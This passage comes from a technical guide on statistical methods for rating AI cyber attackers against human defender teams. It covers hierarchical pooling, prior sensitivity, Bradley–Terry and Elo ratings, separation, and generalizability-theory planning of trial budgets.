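A standard deviation of 0 would give 50% in every column, since all teams would be identical. An extremely large one would bring every estimate near 100%, close to what fixed effects would give. Partial pooling gives estimates between these extremes, and the estimated standard deviation determines where they fall.

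Luettgau and colleagues recommend partial pooling for AI evaluations with fewer than 20 results per group. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, compared partial pooling with three other methods on varying amounts of data. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. This stability doesn't prove the estimates are accurate, because strong prior assumptions also keep estimates steady.

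The GAIA example had few results per task, but it had many tasks and about 11,650 results in all. Live matches have few results per team and also few teams. Partial pooling helps when each team has few results, because it uses the other teams to estimate how much a typical team differs from the average. With only six teams, that estimate is unreliable.

One HiBayES decision rule is also risky in small trials. Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI systems as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other. An attacker that wins 3 of 10 matches has a 95% interval of 11% to 61%, and one that wins 40 of 200 has an interval of 15% to 26%. They are equivalent under this rule, although the first might win more than twice as often. An assessor should claim equivalence only if the interval for the difference in win rates excludes any gap that matters.

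### Too few teams

The six teams lost 2, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 2 of their four matches, a variance of 0.67. If every team were equally strong, luck alone would produce a variance of $4\times0.75\times0.25=0.75$, because each match has a success rate of either 75% or 25%. The observed variance is smaller, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\sigma$, the value that makes the results most probable, is zero.

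The best-fitting standard deviation of team strength is zero, but this isn't evidence that the teams are equally strong. If the true standard deviation is 1, a trial like this one still gives an estimate of zero 26% of the time. An analyst who accepts the zero assumes that every team is equally strong and treats all 24 matches as independent, which makes claims about other teams look too certain.

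Suppose that a seventh team joins and stops all four attacks. The maximum-likelihood estimate of $\sigma$ jumps from 0 to about 1, so four matches change the conclusion from "all teams are the same" to "teams differ substantially". (These calculations, like those for pooling, take the attackers' success rates against an average team as known.)

Collecting more results from the same teams doesn't solve this. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 results from AI agents on nine benchmarks, covering 54 AI models but only 13 scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The estimated standard deviations were almost equal, at 0.78 for models and 0.79 for scaffolds, but the 95% interval for scaffolds (0.06 to 1.74) was three times as wide as the interval for models (0.52 to 1.07). Most scaffolds also appeared in only one benchmark, which made their effects harder to separate. When they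 refitted their statistical model without priors, leaving out part of the data each time, some of the smaller variance components were estimated as zero.

### Checking the prior

A Bayesian analysis avoids estimating $\sigma$ as exactly zero by averaging over all its plausible values. It needs a prior for $\sigma$, and the choice of prior has a large effect when there are few teams. An assessor can measure this effect by repeating the analysis with several reasonable priors.

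The check below uses all seven teams and five priors from published AI evaluations. Luettgau and colleagues used half-normal priors (the right half of a bell curve centred on zero) of three widths for differences between groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) used an exponential prior with a mean of 1. Hardy and colleagues used the positive half of a Student $t$ distribution, which allows much larger values.

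| Prior for $\sigma$ | Median before the results | Median after the results | 95% interval after the results | Seventh team's stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.23 | 50% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 57% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.04 to 2.0 | 64% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.03 to 2.3 | 64% |
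| Half-$t$, scale 2.5 | 1.91 | 1.03 | 0.06 to 3.1 | 70% |

The 28 matches barely change the median under the first four priors, so they add almost nothing to what the analyst assumed about the spread of team strengths. They do make the very large values allowed by the half-$t$ prior less plausible. Depending on the prior, the seventh team's estimated stop rate ranges from 50% to 70% on the same results. A full analysis would also have to estimate the overall level and the attackers' strengths from these matches, which would leave even less information about $\sigma$.

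The narrowest prior isn't credible for human defenders. With $\sigma=0.1$, a team one standard deviation above average has a 52.5% chance of stopping an attacker that an average team would stop 50% of the time. But in the April 2026 student final, one team had already removed the malware that took down nearly all the others. Luettgau and colleagues could use this prior safely because they had thousands of answers per group. The model they tested scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and the data easily outweighed the prior. In a trial with seven teams, the same prior would keep the estimated differences between teams small whatever the match results.

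*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the HiBayES priors as non-informative, whereas Luettgau and colleagues call them mildly informative. In a trial this small, the narrowest of these priors is more informative than either description suggests. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose replacing the single prior with a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of answers they produce.

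That approach suits live matches. An assessor who considers the middle three priors plausible would report a stop rate of 57% to 64% for the seventh team, along with the uncertainty under each prior. The assessor should choose the set of priors before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wanted to call the seventh team exceptional could pick the half-$t$ prior. If the conclusion depends on which of these priors is used, the trial has too few teams to support it.

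## Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings for attackers and defenders

A gap of 2.25 in log-odds means little to most readers, so tournament organisers usually convert strengths into ratings like those used in chess. Many AI model leaderboards do the same. The conversion adds no information, and a rating such as 1,514 can look far more precise than it is when it is based on only a dozen matches.

### The same algebra as the Rasch model

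The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{e^{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}}{1+e^{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}},\qquad \lambda_i=\ln\pi_i.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a competitor twice as strong as its opponent wins two matches in three on average. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

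When attackers meet only defender teams, this formula is the Rasch model, with $\alpha_i$ for the attacker's strength and $d_j$ for the team's. Hamilton and colleagues also link two attackers, A and B, who never meet. If a team loses to only one of them, the Rasch probability that it lost to A is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B. The conditional analysis of the six-team table was therefore already a Bradley–Terry comparison. Ratings also share the Rasch model's main assumption, that no attacker does unusually well or badly against particular teams.

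### Why the two sides need an anchor

Adding the same number to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. For example, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer, sets one model's rating at 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

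One fixed point isn't enough to compare attackers with defenders, because the network and the rules also favour one side. Let $h$ be the advantage of attacking, so that the log-odds of a successful attack are

$$\alpha_i-d_j+h.$$

If every attacker's strength rises by 1 and $h$ falls by 1, the predictions stay the same. We can therefore use the results to compare attackers with each other and defending teams with each other. But if attackers win 75% of all matches, this could be because the attackers are skilled or because the network is easy to break into, and the results can't distinguish the two.

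In chess, every player takes both colours, so the advantage of moving first can be estimated. Davidson and Beaver added a term for this advantage in 1977, according to *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025). In *SWE-Duel*, Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 11 AI coding agents exchange roles in a similar way. In each turn, a Red agent hid a bug in a new software feature and a Blue agent reviewed the code without being told about the bug. The agents' individual results imply that Blue won about 88% of the 1,500 turns. Because the same agents played both roles, this imbalance reflects the task and its rules. For example, a bug counted only if a fresh copy of the agent that wrote it could repair it, and Blue won automatically when Red failed to produce a valid task.

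A single rating for both roles can mislead, even when competitors swap roles. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, ranked first overall and won 98.7% of its turns as Blue but 11.3% as Red. The second-placed agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, won 27.3% of its turns as Red. An assessor who cares about attacking ability therefore needs the Red results separately. *The Token Games* (2026), in which language models set puzzles for each other, likewise estimates the ability to set puzzles and the ability to solve them separately.

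Human defender teams can't play as the AI attacker, so a live trial needs an anchor. One option is a scripted defender on a fixed network, restored to the same state before every match and assigned a rating of 1500. A human team would make a poor anchor because its skill would change as it learned. With the scripted defender as the anchor, an attacker's rating describes its odds against that defender, on that network, under the trial's rules.

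Two trials with different anchors can give the same rating, such as 1700, to attackers of very different ability. *DataTrace* (2026), which rates AI systems against diagnostic tasks, treats ratings as directly comparable only when the tasks, tools, prompt, budget and prior are the same.

### Three matches on the Elo scale

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, updates ratings after every match. If the attacker has rating $R_A$ and the defender team $R_D$, the attacker's expected score is

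$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_D-R_A)/400}}.$$

After the match, the attacker's new rating is

$$R_A'=R_A+K(S-E),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The step size $K$ sets how far one result can move a rating, and the defender's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a lead of 200 means a 76% chance of winning and a lead of 100 means 64%. One unit of log-odds equals $400/\ln 10$, or 173.7 points. In the six-team table, A's estimated lead over B is therefore 391 points, with an exact 95% interval from about 5 to about 1,070.

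Suppose A and three defender teams all start at 1500, and $K$ is 32:

| Match | Result | A's rating before | Expected score | Change | A's rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against team 1 | win | 1500.0 | 0.500 | +16.0 | 1516.0 |
| Against team 2 | win | 1516.0 | 0.523 | +15.3 | 1531.3 |
| Against team 3 | loss | 1531.3 | 0.545 | −17.4 | 1513.8 |

A would finish on 1516.7 if the matches took place in reverse order, and on 1507.5 with the original order and $K=16$. Fitting all three matches at once, with the teams fixed at 1500, instead gives A an estimated rating of 1620. This is the rating that corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, since A won two of the three matches. Three matches are too few to trust either method, and the Elo figure mostly reflects the starting value.

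The order matters more in a longer trial. Suppose A wins six of twelve matches against teams whose ratings stay at 1500:

| Step size | Six wins, then six losses | Six losses, then six wins | All matches fitted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K=16$ | 1494 | 1506 | 1500 |
| $K=32$ | 1479 | 1521 | 1500 |
| $K=64$ | 1434 | 1566 | 1500 |

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in simulated contests of 1,000 matches between two language models. When the better model won only slightly more than half of its matches, updating the ratings through the matches in a single order could rank the models wrongly, especially with a large $K$. Averaging over at least 100 random orders made the ratings stable. A joint fit doesn't depend on the order, so it is the better choice for AI attackers that stay the same throughout a trial. *SocialGym* (2026), which rates language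 models in social games, used a joint fit partly because six episodes per pair were too few for Elo updates to converge.

Elo has an advantage when the aim is to predict the next result. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis and votes on AI models, and rejected it for all eight. Even so, Elo or a close variant predicted results better than more flexible systems in six of them. In those six, the average number of games per player ranged from 39 to 201, too few for the flexible systems to estimate their extra terms well. Live trials have even fewer matches per team, so a simple model with known faults may predict better than a complicated one.

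### How uncertain a rating is

A match that the attacker wins with probability $p$ provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about its log-odds. After $n$ independent matches against opponents of known, equal strength, the standard error in rating points is

$$\frac{173.7}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For an attacker as strong as its opponents, $p=0.5$ and the standard error is $347/\sqrt n$ Elo points. Ten matches therefore give a 95% interval of about ±215 points. Narrowing this to ±50 points, which corresponds to win rates between 43% and 57%, takes about 186 matches. The same precision takes about 516 matches for an attacker that wins 90% of the time, because one-sided matches provide less information.

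The formula gives slightly too narrow an interval for small trials. The exact interval for five wins in ten, converted to rating points, is ±255. When two attackers play ten separate matches each, the interval for the difference between their ratings is about ±305 points, even if the strengths of their opponents are known. The formula also assumes that matches are independent. With the variance components of the hypothetical trial, twelve matches give an interval of roughly ±260 points for a claim about similar teams and networks, compared with ±197 if the matches were independent.

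Published ratings of AI models use far more results. In the chess ratings from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads 39 models with 1,648 points and an interval of about ±39. Achieving that precision would take about 300 games by the formula above, even against evenly matched opponents of known strength. *DashArena* (2026) used 3,325 comparisons to rank eight models on building data dashboards. The leading group was stable, but small studies could not separate the models with similar ratings in the middle.

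The top place can still depend on very few results. Huang and colleagues changed the leader on Chatbot Arena by removing 0.003% of the votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied seven sets of comparisons, including 278 matches between ten tennis players. Reversing the results of three of those matches, or removing six matches, changed the top-ranked player.

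Both teams searched for the most damaging changes, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that random changes barely affected the rankings. The top two competitors were therefore nearly tied, which a confidence interval on the difference between them should also show. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the new order to hold with non-overlapping intervals, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average. An assessor with two dozen matches can reverse each result in turn and report how far the ratings move.

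### Undefeated attackers and separate schedules

If an attacker wins every match, raising its rating always improves the fit, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that all the ratings are finite only if, however one divides the competitors into two groups, at least one member of each group has beaten a member of the other.

The six-team table barely meets Ford's condition. If B had lost its match against team 6 on the second network, then B, team 2 and team 4 would have no wins against anyone outside their own group. Changing that one result out of 24 would raise A's estimated lead over B from 391 points to infinity. If B had instead beaten team 3 on the first network, the lead would fall to 271 points.

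Statisticians call the problem complete separation when a model's terms divide the wins from the losses perfectly, and quasi-complete separation when they do so for only some of the matches. Some comparisons may still have finite estimates. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a procedure for analysing such results by tracing wins through a diagram of the matches.

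Several methods keep ratings finite. Firth's penalty multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. For one attacker against equal opponents of known strength, this factor is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which has the same effect as adding half a win and half a loss. Another option is a prior on the ratings. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates things that AI models build, uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 800 points. A random-effects model also assumes a normal distribution, but estimates its standard deviation from the results.

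GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins in twelve runs on Zero Energy show how much the choice matters. In this table, the range counts as an opponent of fixed strength, and both priors are centred on that strength:

| Method | Estimated lead over the range |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 800 | 714 points |
| Firth's penalty | 559 points |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 200 | 341 points |

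With Firth's penalty, GPT-6 Astra's eleven wins in eleven completed runs give it a lead of 545 points. GPT-6.2 Astra, with twelve wins in twelve, ranks 14 points higher only because it completed one more run. The exact lower limit on the win probability, 74%, is a better summary of twelve wins in twelve. It corresponds to a lead of at least 178 points, with no upper limit.

Penalties and priors, like partial pooling, pull ratings based on few matches towards the average, so a new attacker with a middling rating may still be strong.

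Ratings also fail when the schedule splits into separate parts, as when A meets only teams 1 to 3 and another attacker, C, meets only teams 4 to 6. Adding one match between A and team 4 connects the parts but does not satisfy Ford's condition, because only one part can win that match, and the estimated gap between them is then infinite. Each part must win at least one connecting match, and with only two such matches the standard error of the gap is at least 246 points. An assessor who wants to compare attackers from different trials should plan many shared opponents from the start.

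### Results that one number cannot represent

A single rating puts all competitors in one order, so it can't represent a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found such a cycle among two versions of AlphaGo (labelled v and p) and Zen, all programs that play Go.

| Result | Actual frequency | Predicted by Elo | Predicted by extended Elo |
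|---|---|---|---|
| v beats p | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| p beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats v | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version of Elo gives each program two more numbers, which describe its style of play, and picks the right favourite in all three.

Attackers don't play each other, so the shortest cycle in a live trial involves two attackers and two teams: A beats team 1, team 1 stops B, B beats team 2, and team 2 stops A. This is the attacker-by-team interaction again, and it makes ratings depend on which teams take part. In the earlier example, three teams always lose to A and always stop B, three do the reverse, and the two attackers have equal ratings. If four teams lose only to A and two lose only to B, the joint fit puts A 241 points ahead. Reversing the mix puts B ahead by the same amount, although neither attacker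 has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same weakness in Elo, which can give an agent a higher rating just because the contest includes many copies of an opponent it beats.

Defenders' ratings depend on the mix of attackers too. CAGE 4 is a simulated network where software defenders lose points as an attack does damage. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), one defender averaged −187 against the standard attacker and −1,116 against an attacker called Wrecker. A rule-based defender averaged about −275 against Wrecker. A rating based only on the standard attacker would not have shown how much worse the first defender does against Wrecker.

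Extended Elo won't solve this in a small trial. With two attackers and six teams, the assessor already has to estimate seven independent rating differences, and two more numbers for each competitor would add more unknowns than a dozen matches can support. The assessor should publish the result of every pairing next to the ratings, so that readers can see whether an attacker's wins came against only a few teams.

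Partial successes cause a similar problem. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes 23 matches in which AI teams attacked and defended at the same time. Twelve were draws, usually because neither side captured anything, and only 3 of the 11 wins came from captured flags. A rating based on these wins would mostly measure something other than the ability to break in.

Rating systems commonly count a draw as half a win. If a foothold on an internal machine is scored the same way, the ratings again depend on the weight chosen for it. In the earlier example of footholds and copied files, A leads by 32 rating points against equal teams of known strength if a foothold counts as 0.5 of a win, and B leads by 39 if it counts as 0.7.

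Ordinal models avoid fixed weights by estimating how hard each stage is to reach. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists several. However, the usual ordinal model still gives each attacker one rating, so the higher-rated attacker is predicted to do better at every stage. In this example, B got in more often and A copied the file more often, so separate ratings for getting in and copying the file would describe them better.

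### Defenders who improve during the trial

A joint fit assumes that strengths stay constant. Suppose, as before, that a team's chance of losing to A falls from 80% at their first meeting to 25% at the twelfth. The team has gained 432 points relative to A, but a joint fit gives a constant gap of about 17 points in A's favour, wrong for both the first match and the last. Elo ratings can track the improvement, but they lag behind it if $K$ is small and also react strongly to chance results if $K$ is large.

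The analyst can add a practice term to the model. If $m$ is the number of matches a team has already played, the log-odds of a successful attack become

$$\alpha_i-d_j+h-\gamma m,$$

where $\gamma$ is the improvement per match. If the attackers' software doesn't change, the analyst can attribute a steady trend to the defenders.

Even so, the six-team trial is too small to measure practice well. Each team plays four matches, and the 95% interval for the improvement per match is at best about ±124 points. The team in the example improved by about 39 points per match. The trial would probably miss this effect, even though it would lower an attacker's apparent rating by about 118 points by the fourth match. The assessor should therefore include the practice term even if it isn't statistically significant, and balance the order in which teams meet the attackers.

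## Dividing a fixed budget among defender teams, networks and reruns

An assessor who finds the six-team trial too imprecise can recruit more teams, build more networks or repeat matches. These options cost different amounts and average out different sources of variation, so precision can vary widely depending on how the same budget is spent.

### Predicting the precision of a planned trial

Generalizability theory was developed for this kind of choice. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological and educational measurement, and Robert Brennan wrote a textbook on it in 2001. The G study estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as teams or networks. The D ("decision") study then uses those estimates to calculate the predicted precision of trials not yet run. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability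 Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied both steps to human and AI grading of essays written in Chinese.

For live matches, write the result of run $r$ against team $j$ on network $k$ as

$$Y_{jkr}=\mu+t_j+w_k+u_{jk}+e_{jkr},$$

where $t_j$ is the effect of the team, $w_k$ the effect of the network, $u_{jk}$ their interaction and $e_{jkr}$ the luck of the match. Suppose that every one of $n_t$ teams plays $n_r$ matches on every one of $n_w$ networks. The average result then contains the average of $n_t$ independent team effects, which has variance $\sigma_t^2/n_t$, however many matches each team plays. The same reasoning for the other terms gives

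$$\text{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w}+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n_tn_w}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_tn_wn_r}.$$

Reruns reduce only the last term. With the hypothetical components (0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.16), the formula predicts these standard errors for one attacker's success rate against similar teams on similar networks:

| Design | Matches | Matches per team | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
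| 6 teams on 2 networks, one run each | 12 | 2 | 0.191 |
| 6 teams on 2 networks, five runs each | 60 | 10 | 0.161 |
| 6 teams on 2 networks, unlimited runs | unlimited | unlimited | 0.153 |
| 6 teams on 4 networks, one run each | 24 | 4 | 0.147 |
| 12 teams on 2 networks, one run each | 24 | 2 | 0.161 |
| 6 teams and 4 networks, each team on two of them | 12 | 2 | 0.171 |
| 12 teams and 4 networks, each team on one of them | 12 | 1 | 0.161 |

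Going from one run to five takes 48 more matches and lowers the standard error by 16%. Adding two networks instead takes 12 more matches and lowers it by 23%.

In the last two designs, the teams don't play on every network, but each network hosts the same number of matches. Twelve matches spread over twelve teams and four networks give as precise an estimate as sixty matches spread over six teams and two networks.

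Variance components measured in other fields show the same pattern. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analysed ratings of 299 students in clinical settings, with three people rating each student on two occasions. Differences linked to the raters made up 59% of the variance, and differences between occasions with the same rater made up 18%. The reliability of an average rating is the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences between students. Given those components, an average of fifteen ratings has a reliability of 0.29 if one person gives them all and 0.83 if fifteen people give one each.

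### Estimating the components from a pilot

The traditional estimates come from mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of those deviations that can vary independently. For teams, the analyst takes each team's average, squares its distance from the overall average, adds up the squares, multiplies by the number of matches per team and divides by $n_t-1$. Luck and interaction also spread the team averages apart, so the expected mean squares are

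$$\begin{aligned}
E(MS_{\text{team}})&=\sigma_e^2+n_r\sigma_u^2+n_rn_w\sigma_t^2,\\
E(MS_{\text{network}})&=\sigma_e^2+n_r\sigma_u^2+n_rn_t\sigma_w^2,\\
E(MS_{\text{interaction}})&=\sigma_e^2+n_r\sigma_u^2,\\
E(MS_{\text{rerun}})&=\sigma_e^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The analyst replaces the expected values with the observed ones and solves from the bottom up. For example, the estimate of $\sigma_t^2$ is $(MS_{\text{team}}-MS_{\text{interaction}})/(n_rn_w)$.

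With only one match per pairing, the last line is missing and the analyst can estimate only the sum $\sigma_e^2+\sigma_u^2$. The sum is enough to plan another trial with one match per pairing, because the formula then divides both components by the same number, but it isn't enough to predict what reruns would add. As Zhou and colleagues note for programming tests, an assessor has to repeat some runs to find out whether repeating them is worthwhile.

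A small pilot can estimate variances so badly that they come out negative, as attacker A's twelve results in the six-team table show. Three teams lost both matches to A and three lost one. A won five of six matches on the first network and four of six on the second. The mean squares are 0.150 for teams, 0.083 for networks and 0.283 for interaction and luck together. The estimated team variance is therefore $(0.150-0.283)/2=-0.067$, and the estimated network variance is $-0.033$.

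Variances can't be negative, so analysts usually report such estimates as zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes one convention, which sets negative values to zero only after using them to solve for the other components. Here, an assessor who accepted the zeros and treated the remaining variance of 0.283 as luck would predict a standard error of 0.07 for the sixty-match design, whereas the hypothetical components give 0.16.

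Even if results were normally distributed, a pilot with six teams and two networks would estimate the team variance of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.10, and the estimate would be negative about 35% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.02, half the value being estimated, would take 126 teams. Yes/no results can also make the standard error itself inaccurate. In simulations in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability* (Li, 2023), the traditional method's standard errors for the variance components were accurate with normal data, but one was off by more than 128% with yes/no data.

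Published pilots are often too small for this purpose. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five AI models across four scaffolds and four benchmarks, and estimated the reliability of the models' average scores at 0.25 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.88). The projected reliability for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks was 0.51, but it relies on the same uncertain components. In medicine, pilot trials that randomise whole groups of patients have eight groups on average, according to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*. A pilot with ten groups of 50 might show only that a proportion lies between 30% and 70%.

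A small pilot is also an unreliable basis for deciding which pairings should get more matches. Neyman allocation assigns more runs to groups whose results vary more, which is efficient if the variances are known. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise in a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than giving every group the same number of runs.

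Variance components also depend on the attacker. If an attacker wins 10% of its matches, the total variance of its results is 0.09, so the components measured for an evenly matched attacker, which add up to 0.25, cannot apply to it. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) found only modest differences of this kind in automated essay scoring, where the dependability of scores fell from 0.88 for the essays with the most predictable wording to 0.84 for those with the least predictable. Even that difference changed the number of scoring systems recommended in a D study.

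### Adding costs

Suppose the claim is about similar teams on one network. Each team costs $c_g$ to add, each match costs $c_r$, and each of $G$ teams plays $n$ matches. The budget is $C=G(c_g+nc_r)$. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between teams and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance from luck, the variance of the average is $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/n)/G$. Substituting $G=C/(c_g+nc_r)$ and multiplying out gives

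$$\frac1C\left(\sigma_b^2c_g+\sigma_e^2c_r+n\sigma_b^2c_r+\frac{\sigma_e^2c_g}{n}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $n$. One rises with $n$ and the other falls, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of matches per team is therefore

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_r}\times\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

If adding a team costs four times as much, each team should play only twice as many matches. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) derives the same rule for a language model's repeated answers to prompts. When a new prompt costs nothing extra, one answer per prompt is always best.

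An assessor can easily get $c_r$ wrong by leaving out staff time. Suppose that a team has five members who each cost \$100 an hour. A day of briefing and practice costs \$4,000. Each eight-hour match costs another \$4,000 in staff time, plus \$168 in computing for the AI attacker, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. An assessor who counts only the computing as the cost of a rerun would use \$8,000 per team, for the briefing and one day of play, and \$168 per match. With the hypothetical components for one network ($\sigma_b^2=0.06$ and $\sigma_e^2=0.16$), the rule then gives eleven matches per team.

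But the defenders have to work through every rerun, so each one really costs \$4,168, and the rule gives 1.6. With \$100,000 to spend, the choices are:

| Matches per team | Teams | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.135 | ±30 points |
| 2 | 8 | 0.132 | ±31 points |
| 11 | 2 | 0.193 | wider than 0% to 100% |

Two matches per team give the smallest standard error, as the rule predicts. But one match per team gives a slightly narrower interval, because the $t$ multiplier, which the rule leaves out, is smaller with more teams. Playing each team once also keeps defenders from learning from earlier matches, so it is the better choice here.

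Reruns are more useful in a paired comparison of attackers A and B because general team skill cancels out. In the hypothetical trial, this lowers $\sigma_b^2$ from 0.06 to 0.02, so the rule gives 1.7 times as many matches per team at the same cost ratio.

Reruns are also worth more on networks without human defenders, where a rerun costs only the computing. Suppose that a network like Zero Energy costs \$100,000 to build. Zhou and colleagues found that the ratio of luck to lasting differences was 0.28 for their programming problems. If the same ratio held for networks, the rule would give 13 runs per network, about the same as the ten or twelve that AISI used. AISI's number of runs is therefore reasonable even for an assessor who wants to generalise to other networks, but that assessor would need to spend the rest of the budget on more networks.

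The inputs don't have to be exact, because precision changes slowly around the best value. Zhou and colleagues calculated that their design, with five runs per problem, would give intervals only 1.3% wider than the best design would if new problems cost ten times as much as they had assumed, and 9% wider if new problems cost a tenth as much.

The square-root rule does not fully solve the problem when teams, networks and matches each have their own price. *New roles of Lagrange multiplier method in generalizability theory* uses calculus to find the best sample sizes for evaluating college teachers within a budget. For a small trial, it is easier to list every affordable design and compute its cost and standard error. For example, if a simpler network costs \$20,000, the sixty-match design costs about \$314,000, while twelve teams playing one match each on four networks cost about \$178,000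 for the same standard error of 0.161.

### Hidden error in language-model evaluation

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is the most detailed recent application of these methods to AI testing. Many evaluations use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. The usual standard error reflects the sample of questions but not the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. A different judge might have given a different score, and adding questions does not reduce that uncertainty.

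One of Messing's examples is AILuminate, a test of whether AI systems give unsafe answers. Three judges graded 141 answers from four AI systems, using five versions of the instructions and repeating each grading eight times. The judges' general leniency or strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions and the repeated gradings each accounted for less than 0.5% by themselves.

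In this test and in a study of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so correct intervals would be about two to three times as wide. Messing also had three language models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, and checked how often the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and instructions. With one judge and one set of instructions, that share fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons, because more data narrowed the interval around that one judge's answer.

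For AILuminate, Messing then projected the cost and precision of 360 other designs. Compared with one judge and one set of instructions:

| Change to the design | Cost | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer answers, more judges | same | 9% |
| Three judges and three sets of instructions | 9 times | 49% |
| Three judges, five sets of instructions, eight repeats | 120 times | about 5% more than the row above |

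The projections for judges are less certain than they appear from these figures, because three judges provide little information about how much judges vary in general. When each judge was left out in turn, the share of variance from all judge-related sources ranged from 68% to 83%. This supports the conclusion that judges matter most, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how much a fourth judge would help.

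Messing tested the approach more directly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, using a pilot of 30 questions to guide the choice between new questions, new wordings and repeats. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the guided design at the same budget. A simpler plan of one run per question could not improve after it had used every available question. The guided design moved on to new wordings and roughly halved the error.

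Hardy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI agents. Even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings on a benchmark by at most 0.10, because the benchmarks used so few scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than \$47,000, but a more balanced allocation achieved comparable reliability for about \$19,000.

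Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors likely to vary in use. This is good advice when each observation is a cheap call to a language model. In a live exercise, however, a pilot would usually have to be larger than the trial it was meant to plan in order to estimate the variance components well.

### What is known about cyber defence

No published exercise has reported these components for AI intrusions against human defenders. The closest measurement comes from CIDeX 2025, an exercise on the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber range. According to *AEGIS* (2026), six defender teams each faced three attack scenarios over three days. Afterwards, 75 participants rated how challenging, believable and instructive each scenario was. Ratings from the same person had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.83, so the 225 ratings carried about as much information as 87 independent ones. These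 correlations measure how consistently each person answered a questionnaire, so they can't be used to estimate how much teams differ in their ability to stop an attack.

The exercise did have a suitable structure, because all six teams faced the same two human-written scenarios. If organisers of such exercises recorded whether each attack succeeded, each exercise would produce a six-by-two table of results. One table would be as uninformative as the pilot above, but an assessor could combine tables from many exercises.

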